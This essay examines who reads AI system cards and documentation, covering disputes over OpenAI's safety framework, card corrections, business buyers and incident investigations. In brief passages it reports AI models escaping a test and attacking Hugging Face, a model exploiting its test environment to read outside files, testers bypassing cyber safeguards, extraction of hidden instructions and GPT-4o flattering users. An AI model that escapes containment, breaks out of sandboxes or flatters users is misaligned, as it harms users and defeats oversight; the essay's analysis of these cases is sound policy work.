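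The argument depended on a note late in the card, at the end of a section on misalignment and internal use. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards for internal use. OpenAI had meant to require them only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

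Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

The rest of the card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. In the cybersecurity section it writes that the model's success in simulated attacks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government tester saw the model keep making progress over tens of hours of work. Improvement doesn't prove that a model has crossed a threshold, particularly an undefined one. But OpenAI concedes that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would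 not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. If the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, this concession comes close to admitting that OpenAI didn't comply with it.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public decision has settled the allegation. By August OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The wording was a less pressing reason for the revision than an incident in July, when OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. The state sued over that attack in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law,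 and accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies.

The models in the July attack were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI may have changed its monitoring by then. Still, the disputed section of the February card addressed the right danger, that of a model with strong hacking skills being used inside the company under monitoring that couldn't stop it in time. A watchdog, a reporter and several lawyers had all looked at that section, but the argument was mostly about whether OpenAI had broken a rule, and much less about whether the monitoring was good enough.

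SB 53 gives outsiders a reason to compare a card line by line with a company's earlier promises, which few people would otherwise do. It could also lead companies to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum requirement as adopting a plan of the company's choice, being honest about it and changing it as needed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates companies on safety, advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Outsiders could check numerical thresholds more easily, which may be why a company's lawyers would prefer vague ones.

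### Corrections after publication

Companies amend their system cards, and the lists of changes are a rare public sign that somebody has read a passage closely. One example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are versions of the same model, with more safeguards on Fable 5.

The Fable 5 system card of 9 June described a safeguard that would make the model less capable, without notifying the user, when it was asked to help develop other frontier models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Two days later, Anthropic rewrote the passage because the safeguard now passed these requests to an Opus model, as Fable 5's other safeguards did.

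A customer could hardly have detected a hidden loss of quality in so little traffic, so outsiders probably learned of it from the card. It isn't clear whether their objections prompted the change or Anthropic had already planned it. If the objections prompted it, this would be a better result than any of the three cases above, because a published sentence about a safeguard would have led to a product change within two days.

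Other corrections were smaller. A day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation it had credited to the wrong model. It also updated its account of an assessment by Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of Eleos's report, which may suggest that the people most likely to read a given page are those whose work it describes.

OpenAI made more substantial changes to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, explained how one test that tempts the model to misbehave related to that training, and added that observing no failures doesn't show the model is reliable. Anyone who read the card on the first day, as journalists have to, formed a view without those explanations.

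### What coverage picks out

Comparing a few cards with what people wrote about them can illustrate how this selection works, but can't measure it. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, put the cybersecurity risk in the headline. Five days later, Nolan wrote about the note on the framework. Mowshowitz, who reviews new models at length, remarked that OpenAI had published far fewer words and benchmark results than Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day.

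A business that wanted to use the model would have needed other parts of the card. In them, OpenAI explains that the coding agent has no network access by default and describes the risks of turning it on. It also reports that its earlier coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user had edited files during the task, and describes how it trained the new model to leave those edits alone.

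A security firm would have had particular reason to look at the automatic monitor for dangerous cybersecurity requests. The system card reports that, on a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24% of the model responses the monitor flagged belonged in a restricted category, although results on hard cases are a poor guide to ordinary work. False alarms matter to paying customers because OpenAI sends some high-risk traffic to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page of product documentation, describes this rerouting, names the weaker model and predicts that very little traffic will be affected. An engineer who reads that page can learn what matters in practice without opening the card.

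The Mythos Preview card had a wider gap between its most striking and most useful parts. Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI products, suggested in its review that the roughly 40 pages on the model's welfare might be the most surprising section. Vellum's customers might have got more from the appendix. *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that broke the rules, compared with 99.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Its failure rate was therefore about 2.2%, nearly three times the earlier model's 0.8%. Missing this probably did little damage, because Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but it would be one of the more important numbers in the card for a model behind a public chatbot.

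The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a similar mixture. An outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and included it for transparency. The incident is more newsworthy than the findings that follow it, on how the model handles false claims and factual questions, but those findings probably matter to more businesses.

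Some of the most expert testers of frontier models don't depend on the system card, because they have access to the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release and, in about ten hours, found a method that bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI reported the result in the card. For testers like these, the card is partly a place to publish findings, and their private exchange with the developer beforehand may change the model more than the card does.

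### What businesses look at instead

Launch pages show customers performance and price first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with test scores, including 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 99.9% on a test of abstract reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for a model offered to vetted organisations, gives the terms of access and the price, which is $8 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $40 per million output tokens. It refers readers to the system card for safety results.

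Surveys of business buyers fit this order. The *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, a survey of about 150 technical leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, concluded that performance drove their choice of model more than price did. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 23% had made no change and 11% had switched suppliers. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, a survey by another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, found that security and cost were gaining on accuracy as criteria, and that buyers used public rankings as a first filter before testing models themselves.

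Both firms invest in AI companies, including Anthropic in Menlo's case, and both surveys are more than a year old in a fast-changing market. Neither survey shows how many buyers read system cards. "Security" in such a survey usually means protection of the customer's data, which a buyer settles in the contract. The low rate of switching may matter most, because a business that has already decided to take its supplier's next model has little to decide when the card comes out, although it could still use the card to limit what the new model is allowed to do.

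Ignoring the card is often reasonable. Suppose RepairSort's developer wants to rebuild the product on a frontier model. The developer needs to know the price per repair request, whether the supplier will train on tenants' messages, and how well the model sorts a few hundred requests that dispatchers have already sorted. A 319-page card won't contain a test on repair requests, and the developer can run its own test in a day.

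The card becomes useful when it reveals something the developer wouldn't have thought to test. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model follows a deployer's instructions to make deliberately false statements more often than Mythos 5 does, if it judges the harm to be low. It also declines fewer factual questions, so it gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. If the new RepairSort advised tenants on whether a gas smell can wait until Monday, the developer should test for confident wrong answers before upgrading. Overall accuracy is nearly the same for the two models, so a developer who looked only at that would see no reason to run this test.

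### Whether a few expert readers are enough

System cards might work like a company's annual accounts, which few people read, but the analysts and journalists who do inform everyone else. Two cases support this. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, one small group noticed a few sentences deep in a long technical document, and the issue reached a national business magazine within five days. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro case, Fortune reported the missing card about two weeks after the release.

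These readers mostly pass on facts about danger, novelty and broken promises, because their audiences and their own work require them. They served the public reasonably well when the question was whether Google had kept its word. But nobody has a similar reason to tell a landlord's software supplier that a model now declines fewer questions, so a business that follows the news about system cards could know a great deal about blackmail by models and nothing about this change. Financial analysts have clients who lose money when the analysts miss something, whereas most close readers of system cards have no clients among deployers, so nobody complains to them about an omission.

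On this evidence, a few expert readers seem to be enough to hold companies to specific promises and publicize alarming test results, but not to inform businesses of the ordinary limitations that affect them. The evidence is lopsided, though, because allegations and headlines are public, while a consultant who reads a card for a bank and advises against a model leaves no public record.

AI may narrow the gap, since a deployer no longer has to choose between reading 300 pages and relying on the press. One reader of the Mythos Preview card used an AI system to turn its 244 pages into 55 linked summaries in two and a half hours, and published them as the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card Wiki*. A deployer could ask for only the passages that bear on its own product. The deployer would still have to check the results against the card, since the AI agent that Wan and colleagues used to search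 companies' documents missed relevant passages and returned irrelevant ones. It would also have to repeat the search whenever the developer amended the card.

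## What incident investigators use

In four well-documented cases, material published before the failure mostly showed what the developer had promised or warned about. To explain the failure, investigators needed internal records or evidence produced afterwards. This is surprising because documentation ought to be most useful after a failure, when an investigator knows what went wrong and can go straight to the relevant passage, while a deployer reading a system card has to guess which passages will matter.

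| Case | Published before | Internal records | Evidence made afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | A statement of intended behaviour; thin release notes | Test results and testers' doubts | User feedback; OpenAI's two explanations |
| LAION-5B, 2023 | The dataset itself; a warning in a public chat | None made public | Matches with known illegal images |
| AI medical devices, 2010–2023 | Instructions and labels | Manufacturers' own inquiries | Adverse event reports |
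| Ford BlueCruise crashes, 2024 | Owner's manual | Data stored in the cars; design decisions | Police footage; tests on a similar car |

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

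OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) draws almost entirely on internal records to explain how the company came to release a model update that flattered users too much. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its pre-release tests specifically tracked flattery. OpenAI also suspects that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

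Outsiders had almost no documentation to consult. OpenAI describes its safety tests in system cards only for major launches. It didn't announce this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes included too little information about what had changed.

One published document that did help was OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave and has a section against flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, cited it to Fortune (2025) as evidence that the model had departed from the company's own goals. Critics could therefore use OpenAI's own standard to argue that flattery was a fault, but the Spec didn't explain what had caused it.

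A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator looked for the cause by extracting what he claimed were the model's hidden instructions and comparing them with those in use after the withdrawal. But OpenAI had rewritten the instructions on the Sunday night as a first fix, so a difference between the two versions could have been part of that fix. A dated change history would have made the comparison much easier to interpret.

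The programmer Simon Willison had criticised OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as "relatively thin". Willison (2025) likened OpenAI's later, longer account to a good report on a service outage. But OpenAI wrote both and decided which records to describe. The failure also led OpenAI to promise that it would explain known limitations when it announced smaller updates.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

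LAION-5B is a dataset of more than five billion links to online images, with accompanying text. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the dataset included known images of child sexual abuse. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), the researchers found more than 1,000 such images after checking only part of the dataset. They used hashing, which turns a file into a fingerprint that software can compare with those of known illegal images.

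404 Media found public chats showing that the leaders of LAION, the organisation that made the dataset, were aware of the possibility as early as 2021. The story quotes LAION's lead engineer telling a researcher that the team had tried to remove such material but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, holds a copy of the story.

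Few people training a model would have searched the chats for that warning. A datasheet would have been a better place for it. There it could have persuaded a careful developer to scan the images before training, but it still would not have identified any links to remove. The investigators had to do the scan themselves, which they could do because LAION had published the links.

Once the researchers had found the images, the important field in the documentation of other people's models was training data. Fortune (2023) reported that the researchers asked anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and asked platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. Platforms could act on that request because the model's link to LAION-5B was public. When a developer doesn't disclose its training data, a platform can't tell whether such a request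 applies to the model. Taking down the original dataset doesn't remove copies, as the datasets withdrawn in 2019 showed.

### Adverse event reports for medical devices

The FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) links 943 of these reports to 823 AI devices for the years 2010 to 2023 and examines how often basic information was missing.

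| Information | Missing, AI devices | Missing, medical devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% figure may be too high, because the paper's counts give 65%. The comparison is also weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because two products, a blood glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes, account for 594 of the 943 reports. The gaps may mostly reflect how the two manufacturers and their customers fill in forms.

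The location is missing, so an investigator can't compare the patients where the failure happened with the patient groups in the device's documentation.

Some completed fields were misleading. Both reports classified as deaths concerned the glucose monitor, but there was no indication that the device had contributed to either death. Another report, classified as an injury, concerned a heart analysis that wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the error to an analyst and found no fault in the software. An investigator relying on the published category would have suspected the wrong cause.

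Other failures don't show up in individual reports. If a device gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, nobody can tell from that case whether it malfunctioned. But its estimates are far too high if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill. An investigator therefore needs results for many patients and a documented figure to compare them with, such as the range Epic published for its sepsis model.

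Babic and colleagues suggest that labels like the model cards in the US health record rule could greatly reduce errors by analysts. The FDA's database doesn't track such errors, so it can't be used to test this. Labels also help only if people read them. In one reported malfunction of the glucose monitor, the user had used expired test strips, though the expiry date was presumably on the pack.

### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

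The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US government's accident investigator, had much better access to records. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In each crash, the Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

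The owner's manual is the driver's equivalent of a model card. The NTSB compared it with what Ford's staff explained in meetings. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was going faster than 65 mph, because the company worried about false alarms and sudden braking. The manual didn't mention this. It said that the separate emergency braking system worked up to the car's top speed, and it warned of weaker performance at night. The NTSB called this information "somewhat conflicting". Ford's staff said they would not have expected emergency braking to activate in such conditions.

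Spotlight PA (2026) reports a concern that carmakers explain their systems' trouble with stationary objects only in the owner's manual, which many people don't read in full. In this case, the driver wouldn't have learned about the 65 mph limit even by reading every page. Ford knew of the limitation, but the field that should have contained it was incomplete.

The NTSB needed data from the cars' electronic modules to learn what had happened inside the cars, which the manual couldn't show. It could read that data only with Ford's help and a special tool from a supplier. Without that help, investigators couldn't even have established that BlueCruise was on. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds of the five seconds before the crash. The monitoring system still classified him as attentive and gave no alert in that time, because even a 0.2-second glance at the road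 reset its timer. The main BlueCruise module had recorded nothing about that crash.

Based on these records, the NTSB asked Ford to make the monitoring system detect repeated short distractions, and asked the road safety regulator to require cars to record more data about automated driving. None of its six new recommendations was to rewrite the manual. That seems reasonable, since the manual already told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, and both drivers were distracted.

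### What the Federal Trade Commission asked for

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices and demand internal records. In October 2026, it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI after a series of safety incidents. An FTC spokesperson confirmed this in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for marketing materials, documents detailing privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to an unnamed source cited in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026).

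Marketing and privacy policies show what a company told its customers, and incident records can show whether it was true, so using them together makes sense in a consumer protection case. A system card's description of a safeguard could also be evidence of what the company claimed. The press accounts don't mention system cards, but the FTC can download them without a subpoena.

*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that less than two weeks later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies received similar demands. Investigators can ask executives why they approved a release, which a document may not explain. The list of records isn't a general guide to what investigators need, though, because an engineer looking for the technical cause of a failure would probably start with logs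 and version numbers, as the NTSB did, before advertisements.

### Which fields helped

The BlueCruise investigation provides the clearest evidence that investigators use **version information**. The NTSB recorded the exact hardware and software versions and established that both were the latest available, so a missed update couldn't explain the crashes. ChatGPT users had less version information, because OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o without changing its name. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, describe a similar problem with medical devices. Even after tracing a device's earlier versions and finding the clinical evidence, they couldn't always tell how far that evidence applied to the version on sale.

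Known failure modes mattered in both the BlueCruise and LAION-5B cases. The NTSB used the manual to show that Ford had left something out, and LAION's chat messages showed that it had foreseen the problem. The published warning did not help investigators find the cause in either case.

**Intended use** gave investigators a standard to judge against. Adler used the Model Spec this way, and the NTSB judged the drivers against their duty to supervise the car. This field is also the easiest for a developer to use in its own defence. If RepairSort missed an urgent eight-word message about a gas leak, its developer could point to the card's ten-word minimum. An investigator should then ask whether anyone had shown the dispatcher that minimum, and why the software accepted the message.

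There is little evidence that a published **contact** field helped anyone. Ong and colleagues contacted manufacturers for missing evidence, with mixed success, but don't attribute any success to a contact entry in a document. The police couldn't get information about BlueCruise after the Philadelphia crash, and Ford learned of the crash only when the NTSB contacted it about a month later. A contact field may matter more to someone reporting a failure than to an official investigator, who can find the company anyway.

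None of the four investigations relied on a published **monitoring plan**, but the NTSB's findings show why one would be useful. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. Its cars sent data to the company, but not whether an airbag had deployed. Tesla, whose cars report many crashes automatically, accounted for 2,439 incidents in the federal database, about 85% of the total. The NTSB concluded that other companies' crashes were probably underreported. If Ford had published a plan stating which events reached the company, regulators would have had reason not to treat its low count as evidence of safety.

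### What incident databases leave out

There doesn't appear to be a systematic study of which documents people use when they respond to AI incidents, although companies may have examined this privately. Researchers can't learn this from the public incident databases either. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* shows at least 1,697 numbered incidents, linked to published reports. The database includes the LAION engineer's warning because a journalist quoted it. The OECD's incident monitor lets users filter incidents by industry, type of harm and AI task, but not by documentation.

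Mandatory reporting hasn't solved this either. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The inquiries that followed were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered.

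Researchers could take a sample of incidents, find the version of each system's documentation that was online at the time, and check whether it described the failure. They would then need to ask the investigators whether they had opened the documentation. The study would still miss the warnings that worked best, because failures that someone prevented by reading the documentation would not appear in an incident database.

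## The case for shorter, targeted disclosure and the case against

If hardly anyone reads most of what developers publish about their AI systems, developers could publish less, or give each reader only what they need for their decision. Scholars debated the same question about mortgages, restaurants and company accounts long before the first model card. They also had records of who opened the documents, which AI researchers mostly lack.

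### Two theories of why disclosure fails

Mandated disclosure laws require a specialist, such as a lender, to give information to a less expert person who has to make a decision. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar (2014) summarises a book he wrote with Carl Schneider, in which they argue that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The people who most need help with a complex decision are the least able to use complex information. Regulators have tried summaries, charts and scores for decades, with little progress.

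A shorter form reduces overload (too much information in one document) but not accumulation (too many documents). Ben-Shahar gives the example of a mortgage form that a US consumer agency redesigned. It did well in laboratory tests, but it is only one of at least 50 forms that borrowers get at the signing. A firm that builds a product from several models and datasets has a similar problem, because halving the length of one card doesn't reduce the number of cards.

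Ben-Shahar and Schneider add in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) that a rule that doesn't work doesn't need a replacement. In some markets, experts digest information for everyone else without needing a disclosure law. It is doubtful that experts could manage without one for AI, because a reviewer can test a model without the developer's help but usually can't find out what data the developer trained it on. A critic in The Regulatory Review objected more generally that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach, because mandatory disclosure often seems to work.

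In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) examined eight American disclosure systems to explain why disclosure works in some cases and fails in others. They concluded that information has to become "embedded" in decisions people already make. It has to arrive at the time and place of the choice, in a form that suits the person choosing. The company then has to notice the change in customers' behavior and improve its product in response.

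Their model case was Los Angeles County, where restaurants must display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. A diner sees the grade at the door and can go elsewhere. Their contrasting case was hospitals disclosing medical errors. Patients mostly choose a hospital on the advice of doctors, family and friends, their insurance limits the options, and many stays are emergencies. Accurate error rates therefore reach people who aren't making a choice.

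The restaurant case has since become weaker. A 2003 study by Jin and Leslie found that the grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected many more years of data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the grades came in, and that admissions were already falling as it ended. Using the original method, they found the same "effect" in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, defended their result but reported that the decline was insignificant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California.

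Later evidence supports the finding that diners switched to cleaner restaurants, which Ho and colleagues did not re-examine. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp displayed hygiene scores in San Francisco, purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. A warning shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Information at the point of choice can therefore change what people choose, although the health benefit that made the grades famous remains unproven. On a model hub, the nearest equivalent would be a warning beside the download button.

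### Access logs from outside AI

The best record of whether people read terms comes from online software shops. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies, using data from people who had agreed to let a research firm record their browsing. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

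An earlier version, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), gives more detail on a smaller set of companies. Shoppers opened a licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers. Half of those who did spent 29 seconds or less on the page, though the average licence takes eight to ten minutes to read. Shoppers rarely learned about the terms elsewhere, since only three visited a page about licences on any of 25 popular review and news sites. They were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, so the few who read them seem to have done so where they saw more risk.

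Bakos and colleagues tested the "informed minority" theory that a few careful readers protect everyone else because sellers don't want to lose them. The theory depends on what share of shoppers read the terms. Suppose every shopper would pay a price *p*, and fair terms cost the seller *c* per sale while unfair terms cost nothing. A fraction *r* of shoppers read the licence and leave if the terms are unfair. The seller earns *p* − *c* per shopper with fair terms and (1 − *r*)*p* with unfair terms, so fair terms are more profitable only if *r* is greater than *c*/*p*.

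Bakos and colleagues used the prices of support contracts to estimate that a year of maintenance and support costs the seller about 20% of the software's price. For that term to be worth offering, more than 20% of shoppers would have to read the licence, about 200 times the share who opened it. Cheaper terms would need fewer readers, but at the observed rate a seller could justify only terms that cost about 0.1% of the price or less.

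Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, used similar data and found that displaying the licence more prominently had almost no effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who did read it were equally likely to buy whether or not the terms were one-sided.

Companies' annual reports have few immediate readers too. The US securities regulator publishes every listed company's report on its website and has released logs of requests. Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, found that investors requested the average company's report only 28.4 times immediately after it appeared. The median company had nine requests on the day of filing, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2018). Investors can also get reports from company websites and data services, so there are more readers than the logs show.

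Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, examined all traffic to the same site from 2008 to 2011. Most users visited only a few times a quarter, while a small group opened many filings almost every day. A low average can therefore mean that nobody is interested in a document or that a few professionals read it regularly for their work.

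Neither log's findings apply fully to AI. Half of the main products sold by the retailers in the 2009 paper cost $64 or less, and a shopper can't negotiate the licence. A hospital choosing a sepsis alert has more at stake and can ask for changes. The software logs are probably a better guide to how someone downloading a free model behaves than to how a hospital does.

### Shorter, narrower and longer AI documents

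Layering is one way to shorten documentation without deleting anything. *Data Cards* (2022) sorts questions about a dataset into telescopes for an overview, periscopes for more technical detail, and microscopes for the human decisions behind the data. For RepairSort, a telescope question might be "Does the data contain personal information?", a periscope question "How many requests came from second-language writers?", and a microscope question "Why did the firm leave out phone calls?"

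The questions in the overview layer were the easiest to answer but relatively uninformative. The middle layer let people judge quickly whether a dataset suited them. Writers struggled most with the microscopes, because they had to put unspoken knowledge into words, but those answers helped people assess risks and plan how to reduce them. A developer who runs out of time after the overview will therefore have completed only the least useful layer.

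Writing for a single type of reader narrows a document's contents further. The one-page sepsis label at Duke University's hospitals was for clinicians, and the EU's AI Act requires separate documents for authorities, downstream companies and the public. Each document can be shorter, but the developer has to keep several versions consistent whenever the model changes.

Anthropic uses "targeted" differently, to mean that only some developers have to disclose. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes rules for only the largest, with possible thresholds such as annual revenue of around $100 million or annual research or capital spending of around $1 billion. These companies would have to publish a framework for managing severe risks and a system card summarising their tests and safeguards, and the law would forbid them to lie about following the framework.

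This would spare small firms the paperwork, but it wouldn't make any document shorter, and Anthropic's own cards have grown past 300 pages. It also wouldn't help a deployer whose model comes from a small developer. That limit is reasonable for a proposal about catastrophic risks, but it means the proposal doesn't address most everyday failures. Anthropic has an interest in how lawmakers draw these rules, and it argued for flexible standards over detailed ones.

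Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose giving AI safety hazards identification numbers so that software can do part of the reading. Security teams already use public numbers like these for known software flaws, which lets a program check whether a company is running anything affected. If testers found that RepairSort misclassified messages about gas, that hazard would get a number, the card would record whether the developer had fixed it, and each housing association's software could check for it automatically, without anyone opening the card. However, the method suits facts that fit a standard code, and "the training data came from only four landlords" isn't obviously a hazard with a number.

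Other researchers want developers to write more. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, how the test was built, how testers got the best performance out of the model, the results, the comparison with people, and the interpretation. The researchers consulted 23 experts and provide a three-page template.

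Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven criteria went unmet in all three. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of how testers prompted the model, or a result that would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong.

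One of their examples shows how much a small detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting virology experiments, with one correct answer per question. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the original report could have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1 in virology, when the easier test may have been unable to show the difference.

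The Gemini report compared the new model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The comparison with experts is far more informative for someone judging weapons risk than the comparison with earlier models.

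*Evaluation Cards* (2026) also calls for developers to disclose whether they ran unreported tests on earlier versions of the model, and who received the results at each stage before publication.

STREAM is long but targeted at outside experts who check the developer's conclusions. They need more than a one-page summary, including details that a purchasing manager has no use for, such as the level of agreement between graders. Winecoff and Bogen's review for the Center for Democracy and Technology found arguments for both short and long documents. The disagreement over length is mostly about which readers to prioritize.

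### What a field is worth

A rough estimate of a field's value helps writers decide whether to keep it. The value is the chance that someone opens the field, times the chance that reading it changes a decision, times the benefit of that change, minus the effort of writing it. When many people face the same decision, their expected benefits add up.

An imaginary hospital has a sepsis alert that sounds 20,000 times a year. According to the external validation field on the alert's card, nobody has tested the tool outside the hospitals that supplied its data. Clinicians could use this information when deciding whether to trust an alert. The purchasing committee could use it once, to insist on a local test and a better alert threshold before staff start using the tool. All the numbers below are assumptions.

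| | Clinicians | Purchasing committee |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the first year | 20,000 | 1 |
| Chance of opening the field, per decision | 0.1% | 60% |
| Chance that reading it changes the decision | 5% | 10% |
| Benefit of a changed decision | $500 | $200,000 |
| Expected benefit | $500 | $12,000 |
| After $3,000 for writing the field | −$2,500 | $9,000 |

The committee's changed decision is worth so much because it affects every later alert, at an assumed $10 each. The committee accounts for 96% of the expected benefit, even though an access log would record at most one opening by the committee and about 20 by clinicians. The US health agency withdrew its model card requirement partly because clinicians rarely opened the cards, but that reason does not account for the benefit of committee use.

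The answer for the committee depends heavily on the chance that the field changes the committee's decision, which nobody has measured. If that chance is 1% instead of 10%, the field loses $1,800, and it breaks even at 2.5%. There is no publicly documented case of a hospital committee changing course because of a source attribute, so a sceptic could defend a figure below 2.5%.

The expected benefit also grows with the number of hospitals, because one entry can serve every customer. With ten such hospitals, the expected benefit to clinicians alone would be $5,000, more than the cost of writing the field. A field that is cheap to write and widely distributed is therefore easy to justify even if almost nobody reads it.

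This leaves out how extra fields affect the reading of other fields. Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare people's attention to common grazing land, because each new disclosure rule uses up a little more of it. Suppose ten extra fields lower the chance that the committee reaches the validation entry from 60% to 50%. The expected loss is $2,000 per hospital, so each extra field has to bring in more than $200 per hospital beyond the cost of writing it. A field can also do harm, as when correct accuracy figures led people in Correll and colleagues' experiment to trust a discriminatory model.

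### Objections to cutting

The calculation assumes that a field helps only the people who open it. Under the informed minority theory, a few customers who read it can push a developer to improve the product for everyone. The theory may suit business AI better than software licences because business products often have few customers. If RepairSort's developer has ten customers of equal size, and reliable tests on second-language writers would cost 4% of revenue, the tests are worthwhile even if only one customer would leave over the missing results, because losing that customer would cost 10% of revenue.

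But the theory also assumes that the seller can't treat readers and non-readers differently. A developer who negotiates with each customer can send the results privately to the one who asked, and the other customers learn nothing. This is an argument for requiring developers to publish the field even when only one buyer would read it.

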